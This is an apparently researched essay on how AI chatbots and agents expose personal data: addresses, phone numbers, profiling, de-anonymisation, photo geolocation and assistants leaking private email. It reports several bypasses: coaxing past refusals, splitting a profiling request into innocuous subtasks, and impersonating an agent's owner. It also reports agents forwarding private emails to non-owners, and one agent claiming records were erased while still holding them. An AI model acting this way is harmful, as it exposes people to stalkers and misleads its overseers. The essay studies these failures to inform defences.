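This was mild coaxing, since one polite question got around a refusal. The chatbot disclosed general knowledge, though, and no one's personal data. Sherman accepts that a search engine or a social media post could have supplied the same information, but objects that such answers make it easier to find someone's address. That is true, but they help little if the user already knows that these companies exist. A chatbot that refused to discuss the companies would also be less useful to people who want their own addresses taken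 down, because they need to know which ones to contact.

Sherman did not try jailbreaks, and calls for further research on whether they would work and on chatbots made outside the United States.

### Wrong numbers

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers. According to Novak's summary, one of those affected was a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. Their laboratory, the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes the research as ongoing in its notice *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers*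 (2026), so it is too early to use it to measure how often this happens.

The case of the Spanish engineer, who gives only his first name, Fernando, is better documented. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how the messages began in August 2026, when an angry woman demanded a refund for an order she had placed with an online pharmacy eight days earlier. When Fernando explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. A Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT, which had given it as a restaurant's.

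Mistakes like this can also expose the person making contact. One woman, believing she was writing to a clinic, asked about the price of a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. Her message arrived with her name and photograph. Fernando blocked her straight away, but a less considerate stranger could have misused her name, photograph and health information.

Nobody has established why the chatbots gave out this particular number. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) gives two possible explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving numbers from web pages that associate them with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may instead be generating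 the number without any such record, because they produce some sequences of digits more readily than others. Google told the newspaper El País that the answer may have been a hallucination, which is false information made up by a model. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, according to Radar Digital.

A rough calculation suggests that Fernando's repeated contacts weren't just bad luck. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which allows about 200 million. Suppose that chatbots invented a million of them in those three months, with every number equally likely, and that someone contacted each one. Each number would then get 0.005 contacts on average. Fernando could trace only some of his eight contacts to a chatbot, so suppose that four came from one. The probability that a given number gets four is about 0.005⁴/4!, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the chance that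 any of the 200 million does is about one in 200. For all eight contacts, that chance is less than one in a hundred trillion. Probably, then, either some source links the number to businesses or the models are much more likely to generate it than other numbers.

A shared source would more easily explain why models from two companies gave the same number. The failed web search is only weak evidence against a shared source, because a model can reproduce memorised text after the original page has gone offline, as Carlini and colleagues found with GPT-2.

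*Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes Petrini on cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed fake customer service numbers that fraudsters had planted online. A chatbot that repeats numbers from unverified pages can therefore direct users to criminals as well as to people like Fernando.

These cases fall into different types, depending on what the user wanted and whether the chatbot first refused:

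| Case | What the user wanted | What the chatbot gave | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré: Grok | Private people's addresses | Ten current home addresses from 33 names | Plain request |
| Novak: ChatGPT | A journalist's number and address | An old number and an old address | Plain request |
| Sherman: Gemini and ChatGPT | Places to find an address, after a refusal | Companies and public sources | Coaxed, but no personal data |
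| Pérez Colomé: Gemini and ChatGPT | Contact details for businesses | A private man's number | Error |

None of these users got a private person's details by talking a chatbot out of a refusal. Novak tried with Grok, Claude and Perplexity, and failed each time. So the more common problem with contact details may be that chatbots don't refuse to give them out. But the evidence is skewed, because journalists tend to try a few simple requests and stop, and someone who coaxes an address out of a chatbot to harass the person who lives there has no reason to tell anyone.

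The types also need different remedies. Training Grok to refuse would have protected the people on Futurism's list, but similar training would not have helped Fernando. A chatbot could avoid that error by checking the number against the pharmacy's own website, or by saying it doesn't have the number.

### Data brokers and the cost of searching

One defence of Grok is that the addresses were already public. Harrison Dupré grants that Grok may only be searching databases that anyone can visit, and that these databases generally don't break US federal privacy law.

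Many of those databases belong to data brokers. The most relevant brokers here copy public records, link each one to a named person, and put the result online for anyone to search or buy. Sherman reports that a listing often costs a few dollars or even cents, and that brokers rarely vet buyers seriously. Many people don't know that their address is for sale. Abusers have used these brokers for decades to find their victims.

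Most people whose home addresses appear in public records did not choose to make them public. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* points out that people usually have no choice about giving personal information to government agencies and courts. In criminal cases, even the statements of victims and witnesses become part of the public file. An address that reached the web this way is public in a weaker sense than one its owner put on a business card.

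The addresses were also harder to get before. Sherman compares a broker's listing with a paper record in a filing cabinet. A stranger who wants the paper record has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government building, complete a procedure and perhaps wait. He can buy the listing from anywhere in the country for a little money, using only her name and perhaps her approximate age. Grok didn't charge even that, and it saved users from searching the brokers' crowded, hard-to-read sites themselves. Harrison Dupré found that it also seemed to cross-check the listings against social media, workplace websites and school records. Combining scattered facts about a person into a profile that reveals more than each fact alone is called aggregation, and agents can now automate much more of it.

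Small obstacles can matter a great deal when a motive is brief. A man who is furious with a woman on Friday night may no longer want her address by Monday, when the records office opens. If a chatbot gives it to him in seconds, he has it while he is still angry. A determined stalker would have paid a data broker or gone to the office anyway, so the chatbot makes less difference in his case.

Chatbots also get personal details from sources other than brokers. ChatGPT apparently took Novak's old number and address from a 2016 records request to the US Federal Trade Commission, which had ended up online as a PDF where few people would have thought to look.

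Sherman blames the brokers for selling addresses, but argues that AI companies are also partly responsible for the trade remaining legal. The large American developers have pressed for a broad right to collect anything "publicly available" for training, and brokers depend on the same freedom to copy public records. EPIC campaigns for privacy law, so this is an advocate's argument. Developers' and brokers' interests do overlap, but a law could let developers train on public records while banning the sale of searchable lists of home addresses.

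### Practical obscurity

American courts have recognised that public information can still be private in practice. This idea, known as practical obscurity, entered freedom of information law through a 1989 Supreme Court case. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, describes it as the view that personal details in criminal court records can be so hard to find that the law should recognise an interest in keeping collections of them from the public.

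The case began when journalists asked the FBI for the criminal records of several brothers named Medico. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists and was a party to the case, recounts that the lawsuit started in 1979 and took ten years. Two of the brothers died in that time, and the FBI released their files, but not the file on Charles, the last one living. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes that a CBS correspondent could have found information about arrests at local courthouses. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously that the FBI could withhold the compiled record. The privacy interest lay in the compilation, even though anyone could look up the separate facts. Grok's answers were also compilations, listing people's past addresses, employers and relatives.

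Five years later, in *United States Department of Defense v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a request by two unions for the home addresses of federal employees they represented. The unions could already ask these employees for their addresses at work, so in effect they wanted the addresses of people who had chosen not to give them. The Court found that the employees had "some nontrivial privacy interest" in withholding their addresses and avoiding the mail, calls and visits that might follow. It weighed that interest against only the public's interest in learning how the government works, and a list of home addresses would reveal almost nothing about that. The Court acknowledged that telephone directories and voter lists often contain people's addresses, but held that people still have an interest in controlling the information.

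The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to consider who was asking or why. Under the Freedom of Information Act, which governs public access to US government records, a union with a lawful purpose has the same right to a document as anyone else. The Court therefore had to judge the release of the addresses as if anybody might receive them. A chatbot is in much the same position because it usually can't check who is typing. If it gives a woman's address to an old friend who provides only her name, it will also give the address to anyone else who types that name.

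Both rulings concern what government agencies must release. They place no duty on data brokers or xAI, and they don't make Grok's answers unlawful. They are relevant here because they recognize that people can have an interest in keeping information private even when others could find it.

Protecting practical obscurity can hinder journalism, as it did in the 1989 case, which the government won against reporters. The Justice Department called the ruling "strikingly broad" in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). A chatbot that treated every hard-to-find fact about a person as private would likewise get in the way of journalists investigating officials or companies. Withholding home addresses is easier to justify than withholding criminal records, because knowing where someone lives seldom helps the public judge how they do their job.

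### Phone books and search engines

Phone books are the best-known counterexample. Novak recalls that every American city used to distribute one listing the numbers and addresses of nearly all its residents, and that people thought this entirely normal. He thinks the change since then shows that privacy is a social construct.

The case against Grok doesn't depend on the claim that addresses are private by nature, which the phone book refutes. Contextual integrity allows norms to change over time. Phone books also made less information available. Each covered one area, so a reader had to know roughly where to look, and it didn't list people's children, employers or previous addresses. Residents knew the book existed and could get an unlisted number from the phone company. The people on Futurism's list had no comparable way to opt out of Grok's answers, and most probably didn't know that Grok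 could find them.

A more serious difficulty is that people have used search engines to find brokers' pages for years, and anyone can reach many of the same listings by searching for a name. Futurism did not have a person look up its 33 names with a search engine and compare the results, so it is hard to say how much Grok added. If an ordinary search would have found the same ten addresses in a minute each, Grok saved its user about ten minutes of searching.

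Grok gave seven outdated addresses, and about a dozen of its answers included details of the wrong people. These errors are also evidence against the idea that it is far better than a search engine, since a careful user would still have to check its answers. An angry user might skip that check and could turn up at the home of a stranger with the same name.

In other cases, an ordinary search seems less likely than a chatbot to turn up the number. ChatGPT apparently found Novak's old number in an obscure ten-year-old document. A conventional search for Fernando's number returned nothing, yet Gemini gave it to several people. These comparisons are loose, because searching for a number is different from asking for a pharmacy, and Novak does not report looking for his own number with a search engine. Still, they suggest that chatbots sometimes give people's details to strangers who would not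 otherwise have found them.

Even where the search engine comparison holds, it gives the chatbot little reason to answer. A refusal delays an honest user by only a few minutes if the address is easy to find elsewhere, and it protects the person if the address is hard to find. Those delays add up across many users, some of whom have good reasons to ask, such as delivering legal papers or finding a lost relative. But these users have other options. For example, ChatGPT offered to help Sherman write a message asking the person for her address, which would let her decide whether to give it.

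## Agents that profile or identify a person

A stranger who gets someone's address from Grok learns one fact about her. An agent can keep searching and combine what it finds, until the stranger also knows where she works, who her relatives are and which days she is away from home. OpenAI warned in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers ChatGPT's deep research feature, that facts which reveal little separately may together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. The company had updated its rules on personal data, trained the model on new examples and added a blocklist.

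Agents can also work in the opposite direction, from an anonymous post or photograph to a name. Re-identification means linking a text, record or image whose identifying details have been removed to a real person.

### How ordinary facts add up

A few facts can be enough to single somebody out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States.

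A rough calculation shows why. An average ZIP code has about 10,000 residents, and about 5,000 of them share the person's gender. Eighty years contain about 29,000 dates of birth, so the expected number of them who also share the person's date of birth is 5,000/29,000, or about 0.17. If birth dates fall at random, the chance that nobody else shares all three details is e^(−0.17), or about 84%, which is close to Sweeney's figure.

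More generally, if a group has N members and a fraction p of them share each fact, the number of people who fit all k facts is about

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Combining unrelated facts about a person quickly shrinks the group of people they could describe, even when each fact is true of thousands. The facts must be unrelated because learning, for example, that a professor also has a doctorate hardly narrows the search.

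Investigators have always been able to profile and identify people by hand. Older automated methods needed data arranged in tables, such as lists of film ratings, whereas a language model can extract the same kind of facts from ordinary posts and web pages. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the lower cost.

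Chen and colleagues sort what an agent can learn about a person into three tiers. The top tier holds facts that a page states outright, such as an email address. The second holds facts that a model infers from a single source, as with the blogger whose "hook turn" placed her in Melbourne. The deepest holds conclusions that appear in no single source. One volunteer in their study had a public account about hobbies, and none of its posts was sensitive. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough wealth bracket from the times and places of café visits, weekends away and restaurant meals. The volunteer confirmed all three.

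The researchers surveyed 60 other people, who rated conclusions of this deepest kind as the most invasive. But the respondents disagreed widely about whether profiling a stranger from public data invades privacy at all.

### Thirty researchers

For their main test, Chen and colleagues randomly picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent. They gave an automated auditing agent only each person's name and main affiliation. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same job by hand, and human checkers then verified the facts the agent reported.

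| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Correct facts (approx.) | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 89 | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 80 | 14 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 65 | 5 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 15 | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3 a person, but this combines figures from different versions of the agent. The cost is for the Gemini version, which took 21 minutes, while the GPT-4o version took five. Either version is still cheap and quick enough for a stranger with a passing interest in someone to use.

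The agent found four to six times as many correct facts as the three doctoral students, who were not professional investigators. When it used Gemini, it also found a correct photograph of 83% of the researchers, compared with 40% for the students. But the students made no mistakes, while the Gemini version included about seven false facts in each profile and the GPT-4.1 version about 21. A reader would have no easy way of telling which facts were false.

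The number of facts is also a poor measure of harm. Most of what the agent found concerned accomplishments, such as publications and awards, or links to people's other pages. The people surveyed rated accomplishments only 3.1 out of 7 for invasiveness. They rated health and finances 7.0, but the agent found almost nothing about either. It did find where people lived or had lived, and who their relatives and contacts were. On average across the versions, 87% of the facts about location and 94% of the facts about relationships were correct.

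Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary chatbots. Without web search, some often refused to profile the researchers. Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao each refused 70% of the time. Those that answered got almost everything wrong. With web search, GPT-4o's answers were 71% correct, and none of the chatbots refused except Gemini's deep research feature, which refused all 30 requests. To get web search, Chen and colleagues had switched from the developers' programming interfaces to the chatbots' public websites, so search may not be the only reason the other chatbots stopped refusing.

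Academics are unusually easy to profile. Their universities list their posts, publishers list their papers, and many have a personal website that links to everything else. Chen and colleagues chose them partly to see how much an agent could find in the worst case, and partly because academic records are easy to check. A plumber with a locked social media account might have much less of this material online.

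The researchers therefore ran a second test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, a third fewer than it had found about the academics. The volunteers judged 92% of them correct, compared with 79% for the same model in the first test. The rate may be higher because people can confirm inferences about themselves that an outside checker would have to reject. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent.

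So the threat does extend beyond academics, though people who volunteer for a privacy audit may not be typical either. People can also be exposed without posting much themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a student in China whose university kept publishing her photograph, full name and course of study in articles about competitions, even though she had objected. The test is least informative about people who actively hide, such as someone who has left a violent partner. An agent would probably find fewer facts about them, but a correct address could matter more than a long list of facts about a professor.

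### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people who post under invented names. Their targets were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn and so weren't really anonymous. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and made no identification for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

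On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision was 72% to 90%. These users had all made their identities public, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. Someone who wants to stay anonymous will probably mention fewer details about work and home.

The researchers also built a system for matching accounts in bulk. It linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile at 99% precision, where an older statistical method managed 0.1%. In this test, every account had a matching profile among the candidates. In practice many wouldn't, and the system might then name an innocent stranger. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

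π·T / (π·T + π·W + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match among the candidates. Of those accounts, T is the share the system matches correctly and W is the share it matches wrongly. Of the accounts with no match, F is the share for which it still names somebody.

The researchers estimate from a test on Reddit accounts that the system could find 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. With π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09, that requires F to be no more than about one in a million. The estimate may be right, but the researchers tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to establish it. Even if the system named nobody for any of those accounts, F could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. Precision would then be only 1.5%, and nearly everyone the system named would be the wrong person.

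### Interviews with the names removed

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had correctly identified nine. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, and it named 43 people (3.4%) consistently enough to pass repeated checks. Because the interviewees' names remain confidential, nobody outside Anthropic can be certain that these identifications are right.

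Wen and Li therefore made 822 artificial interviews with known answers. They started with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and gathered facts from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview for each person on the same subject as Anthropic's interviews, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human readers could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

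Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of a model, a reasoning setting and access to web search. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of those five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a developer's supervision.

The gap between 48% and 3.4% is largely due to how the researchers built the test. Every identifying detail in an artificial interview came from a web page about that person, so there was always a page to find, while a real interviewee may have none. The checks on the real interviews were also strict and may have excluded some correct identifications. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to the general public, and Wen and Li warn against reading theirs as one.

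The artificial interviews show more about how agents succeed. Wen and Li ran four of the models with and without web search. All four did better with search, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15% to 28% of the people without it, because they had learned enough in training to recognise someone from a description. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified only 2.8% without search.

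Even with search available, models often relied on memory. In 22% of all interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any search result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the model still identified 81% of the people. In another 19% of interviews, it searched for the name only after a result had revealed it, and without search it could identify only a quarter of those people. Removing a person's web pages from search results would therefore prevent only about half of Kimi K3's successful identifications.

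The main obstacle for an agent was finding a page about the right person. No configuration did so for more than 53% of the interviews, but once the name appeared in a search result, the agents gave the right answer 91% of the time. For the six best-calibrated configurations, 89% to 97% of the guesses that the model marked as high-confidence were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all guesses, so a user could get a short, reliable list of names by keeping only the high-confidence guesses.

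The configurations' high-confidence guesses identified, on average, 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications may together fit only one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. This is another reason to treat Chen and colleagues' results for academics as close to an upper limit.

### A hidden name that the agent has already found

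Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. The table gives the average success rate across 12 configurations.

| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities, such as places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Removing phrases that a model had learned to recognise as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
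| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking is common when researchers publish interviews, yet at least one agent configuration still identified the person in 85% of the masked interviews. A phrase that combines a job, a project and a span of years can be distinctive even without a name. False details protected people better, but several agents noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interview less useful to honest readers.

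Telling the agent not to identify anyone seems the most effective defence, judging by its final answers. Under that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting never gave the right name. But the right name had appeared in Gemini's search results for 62% of the interviews and in Terra's for 18%, so the instruction had mainly changed what the agents wrote after searching.

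Across all configurations, the agents withheld a name in 989 runs. In 37% of these, the person's real name had appeared in the agent's search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person in some detail. One agent said it was withholding the identity, then gave the person's field, rank and two institutions, which anyone could put into a search engine to identify the person.

Terra nearly always gave an empty final answer, which protects the person being profiled if the user sees nothing else. The protection is weaker if the user can read the agent's search history or if the agent has saved its results to a file. A test that scored only the answers would have rated Gemini and Terra as equally safe. Wen and Li conclude that developers need to examine what an agent retrieves as well as what it writes.

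### Faces

Photographs contain two kinds of information that developers have treated very differently: who is in the picture and where somebody took it.

When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images in 2023, it trained the model not to name people from their faces. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) cites privacy, facial data laws and the risk of bias. In internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* explains the wider worry by noting that, until recently, nobody could recognise strangers' faces across a whole society. GPT-4 would not name even celebrities, or say whether two photographs showed the same person.

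The rule made GPT-4 less useful to blind people. Those testing it through Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, wanted to know what the people they met looked like. OpenAI settled on letting the service describe faces without naming anyone, though it hoped one day to let blind users identify people as sighted people do. The rule may also have prevented less harm than it seemed to. The Decoder noted that GPT-4, unlike specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, could recognise prominent people but not those with few pictures online.

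The refusals have held up fairly well. OpenAI (2025) reports that its later models o3 and o4-mini passed every test with a plain request to name somebody. With adversarial requests, o3 passed 95% of tests and o4-mini passed 88%. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will refuse to name people in images. Models seem less reliable when they have to follow such a rule without specific training. In *Safe-LLaVA* (2026), researchers told several models not to reveal traits such as race, gender and age. Most still revealed them, and in many categories the models almost never refused.

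### Places

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could usually identify no more than the city where a picture was taken, which made it hard to find anyone's precise location with the model alone. Newer models can locate pictures much more precisely.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes, and asked 13 models where each was taken. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius that California privacy law uses. GPT-5's first guess was precise for 17% of the photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 20%, compared with 6% for 268 people with no particular training. GPT-5's median error was 4 kilometres, while the people's was 37 kilometres. All the models were less accurate on homes than on portraits taken elsewhere.

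GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs, and the Claude models did so for less than a quarter. Some of the missing answers were probably refusals, though others may have been in the wrong format. When the researchers changed how they asked, GPT-4o and two Claude models answered between 74% and 94% of the questions they had previously left unanswered. These new answers were often wrong, and only 4% to 12% of these photographs got a precise one.

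Results from a test limited to California might not apply elsewhere. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 outdoor photographs from around the world that showed no famous landmarks and nothing that directly gave the location. Gemini-3-Flash located 26% of them to within one kilometre and 58% to within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per photograph.

Locating a photograph to within one kilometre leaves an area of about 3.1 square kilometres, which would contain about 9,400 people at a density of 3,000 per square kilometre. That is roughly the population of an average ZIP code, and Sweeney's result shows that a stranger would need few other facts to identify one of them. An agent can combine the photograph's approximate location with those facts.

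People often remove the location data that a phone stores in a photograph, but *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that this leaves the visual evidence. Shi and colleagues found that broad features such as climate and vegetation usually indicate only the region, while small local details reveal the exact spot. They built a tool that alters those details to suggest a different place, which cut the rate at which Gemini-3-Flash located photographs to within one kilometre from 26% to 4%. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested another editing method on models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and report a rate below 5%. Such tools can help people who edit their own photographs before posting them, but not someone who appears in a friend's picture or whose pictures a stranger has already saved.

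### Why refusal rarely stops an agent

Gemini's deep research feature refused to profile any of the 30 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. When the auditing agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model refused for only one of them. The public product may have had extra safeguards, but the requests also differed. The agent divided the work into small tasks, so the model never received a plain request for a stranger's profile.

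Chen and colleagues added an instruction telling the models to refuse to profile private individuals or infer sensitive facts about them. They tested it on four kinds of task within the agent's work. It blocked 7% of the tasks in which GPT-4o had to reason about the collected material, and none of the others. In Wen and Li's test, a similar instruction cut the average success rate from 75% to 22%. The results probably differ because Wen and Li openly asked each model to identify somebody, which made it clear that the instruction applied, while each request in the auditing agent looked like routine office work.

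Concealing the purpose works on real interviews too. Wen and Li searched Anthropic's 1,250 interviews twice, once with an agent told to identify the speakers and once with a series of tasks that never mentioned identifying them. The open search found 42 of the 43 people, and the disguised search found 27.

A model decides whether to refuse each request separately. Employers, journalists and librarians have good reasons to ask for a summary of a news article, or to ask whether two web pages concern the same woman. A model that refused such tasks would be useless for ordinary research. The sensitive fact, such as where her family lives, may not appear anywhere until the agent combines the summaries in the last step. Even if the model refuses then, the user already has the summaries and can often infer the fact himself.

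A developer could look for patterns across many requests instead, and OpenAI says it monitors deep research for abuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect and block re-identification this way, since summarising, searching and ranking are among the most common things people do with these models. Developers also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. And a suspicious pattern may be innocent, because a woman checking what strangers can learn about her would prompt the same searches as a stalker.

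Chen and colleagues suggest that universities and employers publish less personal information by leaving out full names where they aren't needed, not linking people's profiles without permission, and removing hidden data from files. Individuals can do less. The researchers tried planting text on personal web pages to confuse the agent, but it had almost no effect. When the volunteers in the second test saw their profiles, all of them said the information was out of their control.

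## Assistants with access to private records

An agent profiling a stranger has to find traces of her on the open web, but an assistant that can read her friend's email may expose her even if she has published nothing about herself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to make such assistants fail.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, files and chat. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge, but other people could reach it by email or on Discord, a chat service.

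### What the agents refused and what they gave out

The clearest failure involved an agent called Jarvis. The researchers invented an owner for it, a graphic designer named Danny, and put emails containing his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in the mailbox. A researcher with no authority over Jarvis asked for the Social Security number, and Jarvis refused. The researcher then asked for the full email, and Jarvis sent it unredacted.

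The mailbox also held a personal secret about Natalie, another of the researchers. She was in the same position as anyone who confides in a friend who has an AI assistant. Jarvis first listed six emails for the researcher using it, leaving out Natalie's. When that researcher asked it to check, it listed all 18 conversations, including hers.

Another agent, Ash, gave a file listing 124 emails, with their senders and subject lines, to a researcher who was not its owner and had claimed to be short of time. Most of the emails had nothing to do with the researcher. Ash then handed over the full text of nine unrelated emails. A third agent, Doug, gave out its owner's private email address while declining to arrange a meeting with him.

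Ash also exposed people when no one had asked for their information. It published an account of its first week that named six researchers who had not agreed to be named. After one of them complained, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But it still had access to the text of the earlier conversation, and in a private chat it acknowledged knowing the person who had complained.

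Many attempts failed. Jarvis would not alter a bank account number in the stored emails, however much the researcher argued. Attempts to get agents to forge an email's sender or spread disguised instructions to other agents also failed. When one researcher asked both Doug and another agent, Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying.

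These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The refusals are also weak evidence of safety, since several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded.

### Who is asking, and for what

Before sharing an email, an assistant has to judge who is asking, on whose behalf and for what purpose. OpenClaw's instructions identify the model's owner, but the model receives those instructions, a stranger's message and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably verify who wrote each part. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive.

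The successful impersonation shows how easily an agent can misjudge identity. After Ash had refused a researcher's requests for other users' information, the researcher adopted the owner's name on Discord. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account had not changed and refused again. In a new private conversation, without that history, it accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. Giving the agent a permanent record of the owner's account number would help on Discord, but many other services offer no such stable proof of identity.

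Doug and Mira resisted a different false claim, though their reasoning was poor. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected the claim and treated a reply from the owner's Discord account as proof. But an impostor who controlled that account could have sent the same reply. An owner who had lost his account would also have had no way to convince them.

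Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, then forwarded an email that contained it. The same person made both requests, so mistaken identity doesn't explain the difference. The first request was explicitly for the number, and models probably see many similar requests in refusal training. The second was to forward an email, which is routine office work. To protect the number, Jarvis would have had to consider what the email revealed about particular people and decide which of those facts this recipient should have.

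An agent can also lose track of who will see its reply. Ash told one researcher that it would "reply silently via email only", but posted the reply in a public channel, which revealed that there was a secret.

### From questions to tasks

Before agents like these were common, researchers were testing how well language models judge privacy. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test based on contextual integrity. Its simplest questions concern one type of information. The next level adds the recipient and the intended use, and the higher levels require the model to track what different people know. The correlation between GPT-4's expectations of privacy and those of human respondents fell from 0.8 at the first level to 0.1 at the third.

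GPT-4 is now old, and Zhang, Han and colleagues note in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) that a model's answers to questions about privacy poorly predict what it does as an agent. Newer tests therefore give agents tasks and check what they send and to whom. *CI-Work* (2026) covers communication in companies. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests 15 agents on 117 scenarios involving calendars, to-do lists and messages. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) contains 986 longer tasks, each with about six steps.

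| Test | What the rate measures | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CI-Work* | Privacy violations in office tasks | 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 50.9% (Grok-3) |
| Goel and Gurevych | Scenarios with a leak | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Staab and colleagues | Steps with a leak | 10.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 31.9% (Kimi K2) |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a leak | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

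Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest leak rate in one test and the highest in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, so their rates are bound to be high. Goel and Gurevych also searched for difficult scenarios, and they warn against reading their rates as estimates of everyday risk. Staab and colleagues used Gemini models to write their test and judge the results, which may have favoured Gemini. None of these figures measures how often an assistant will leak information for an ordinary user.

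Comparisons within a single test are more useful, and they show that an agent that is good at its job isn't necessarily discreet. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the scenarios, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

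Agents also leak some types of information more than others. In Guo and colleagues' test, they leaked an average of 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This fits what happened with Jarvis, since a Social Security number is easier to recognise as private than a hotel booking. Yet a violent former partner could use a hotel booking to find out where someone will be sleeping.

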